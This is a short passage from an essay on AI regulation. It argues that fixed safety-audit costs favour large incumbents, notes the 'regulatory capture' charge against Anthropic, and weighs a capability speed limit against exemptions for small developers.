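Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. A safety audit costing $20 million a year is 0.02% of revenue for a company that sells $100 billion worth of services, but 20% for one that sells $100 million worth. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" for asking for regulation. Cost-benefit analysis captures only part of this problem. It treats higher profits for a large company at its customers' expense as a transfer, not a net cost, and counts only the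 loss of products that are never made because a smaller company gave up. Analysts seldom know what those products would have been. The speed limit is less open to the accusation than the audits, because it most constrains whichever company has the strongest model, and rivals can use the delay to catch up. Exempting small developers from audits would also reduce the problem, but the exemption would cover any small developer that turned out to be dangerous.
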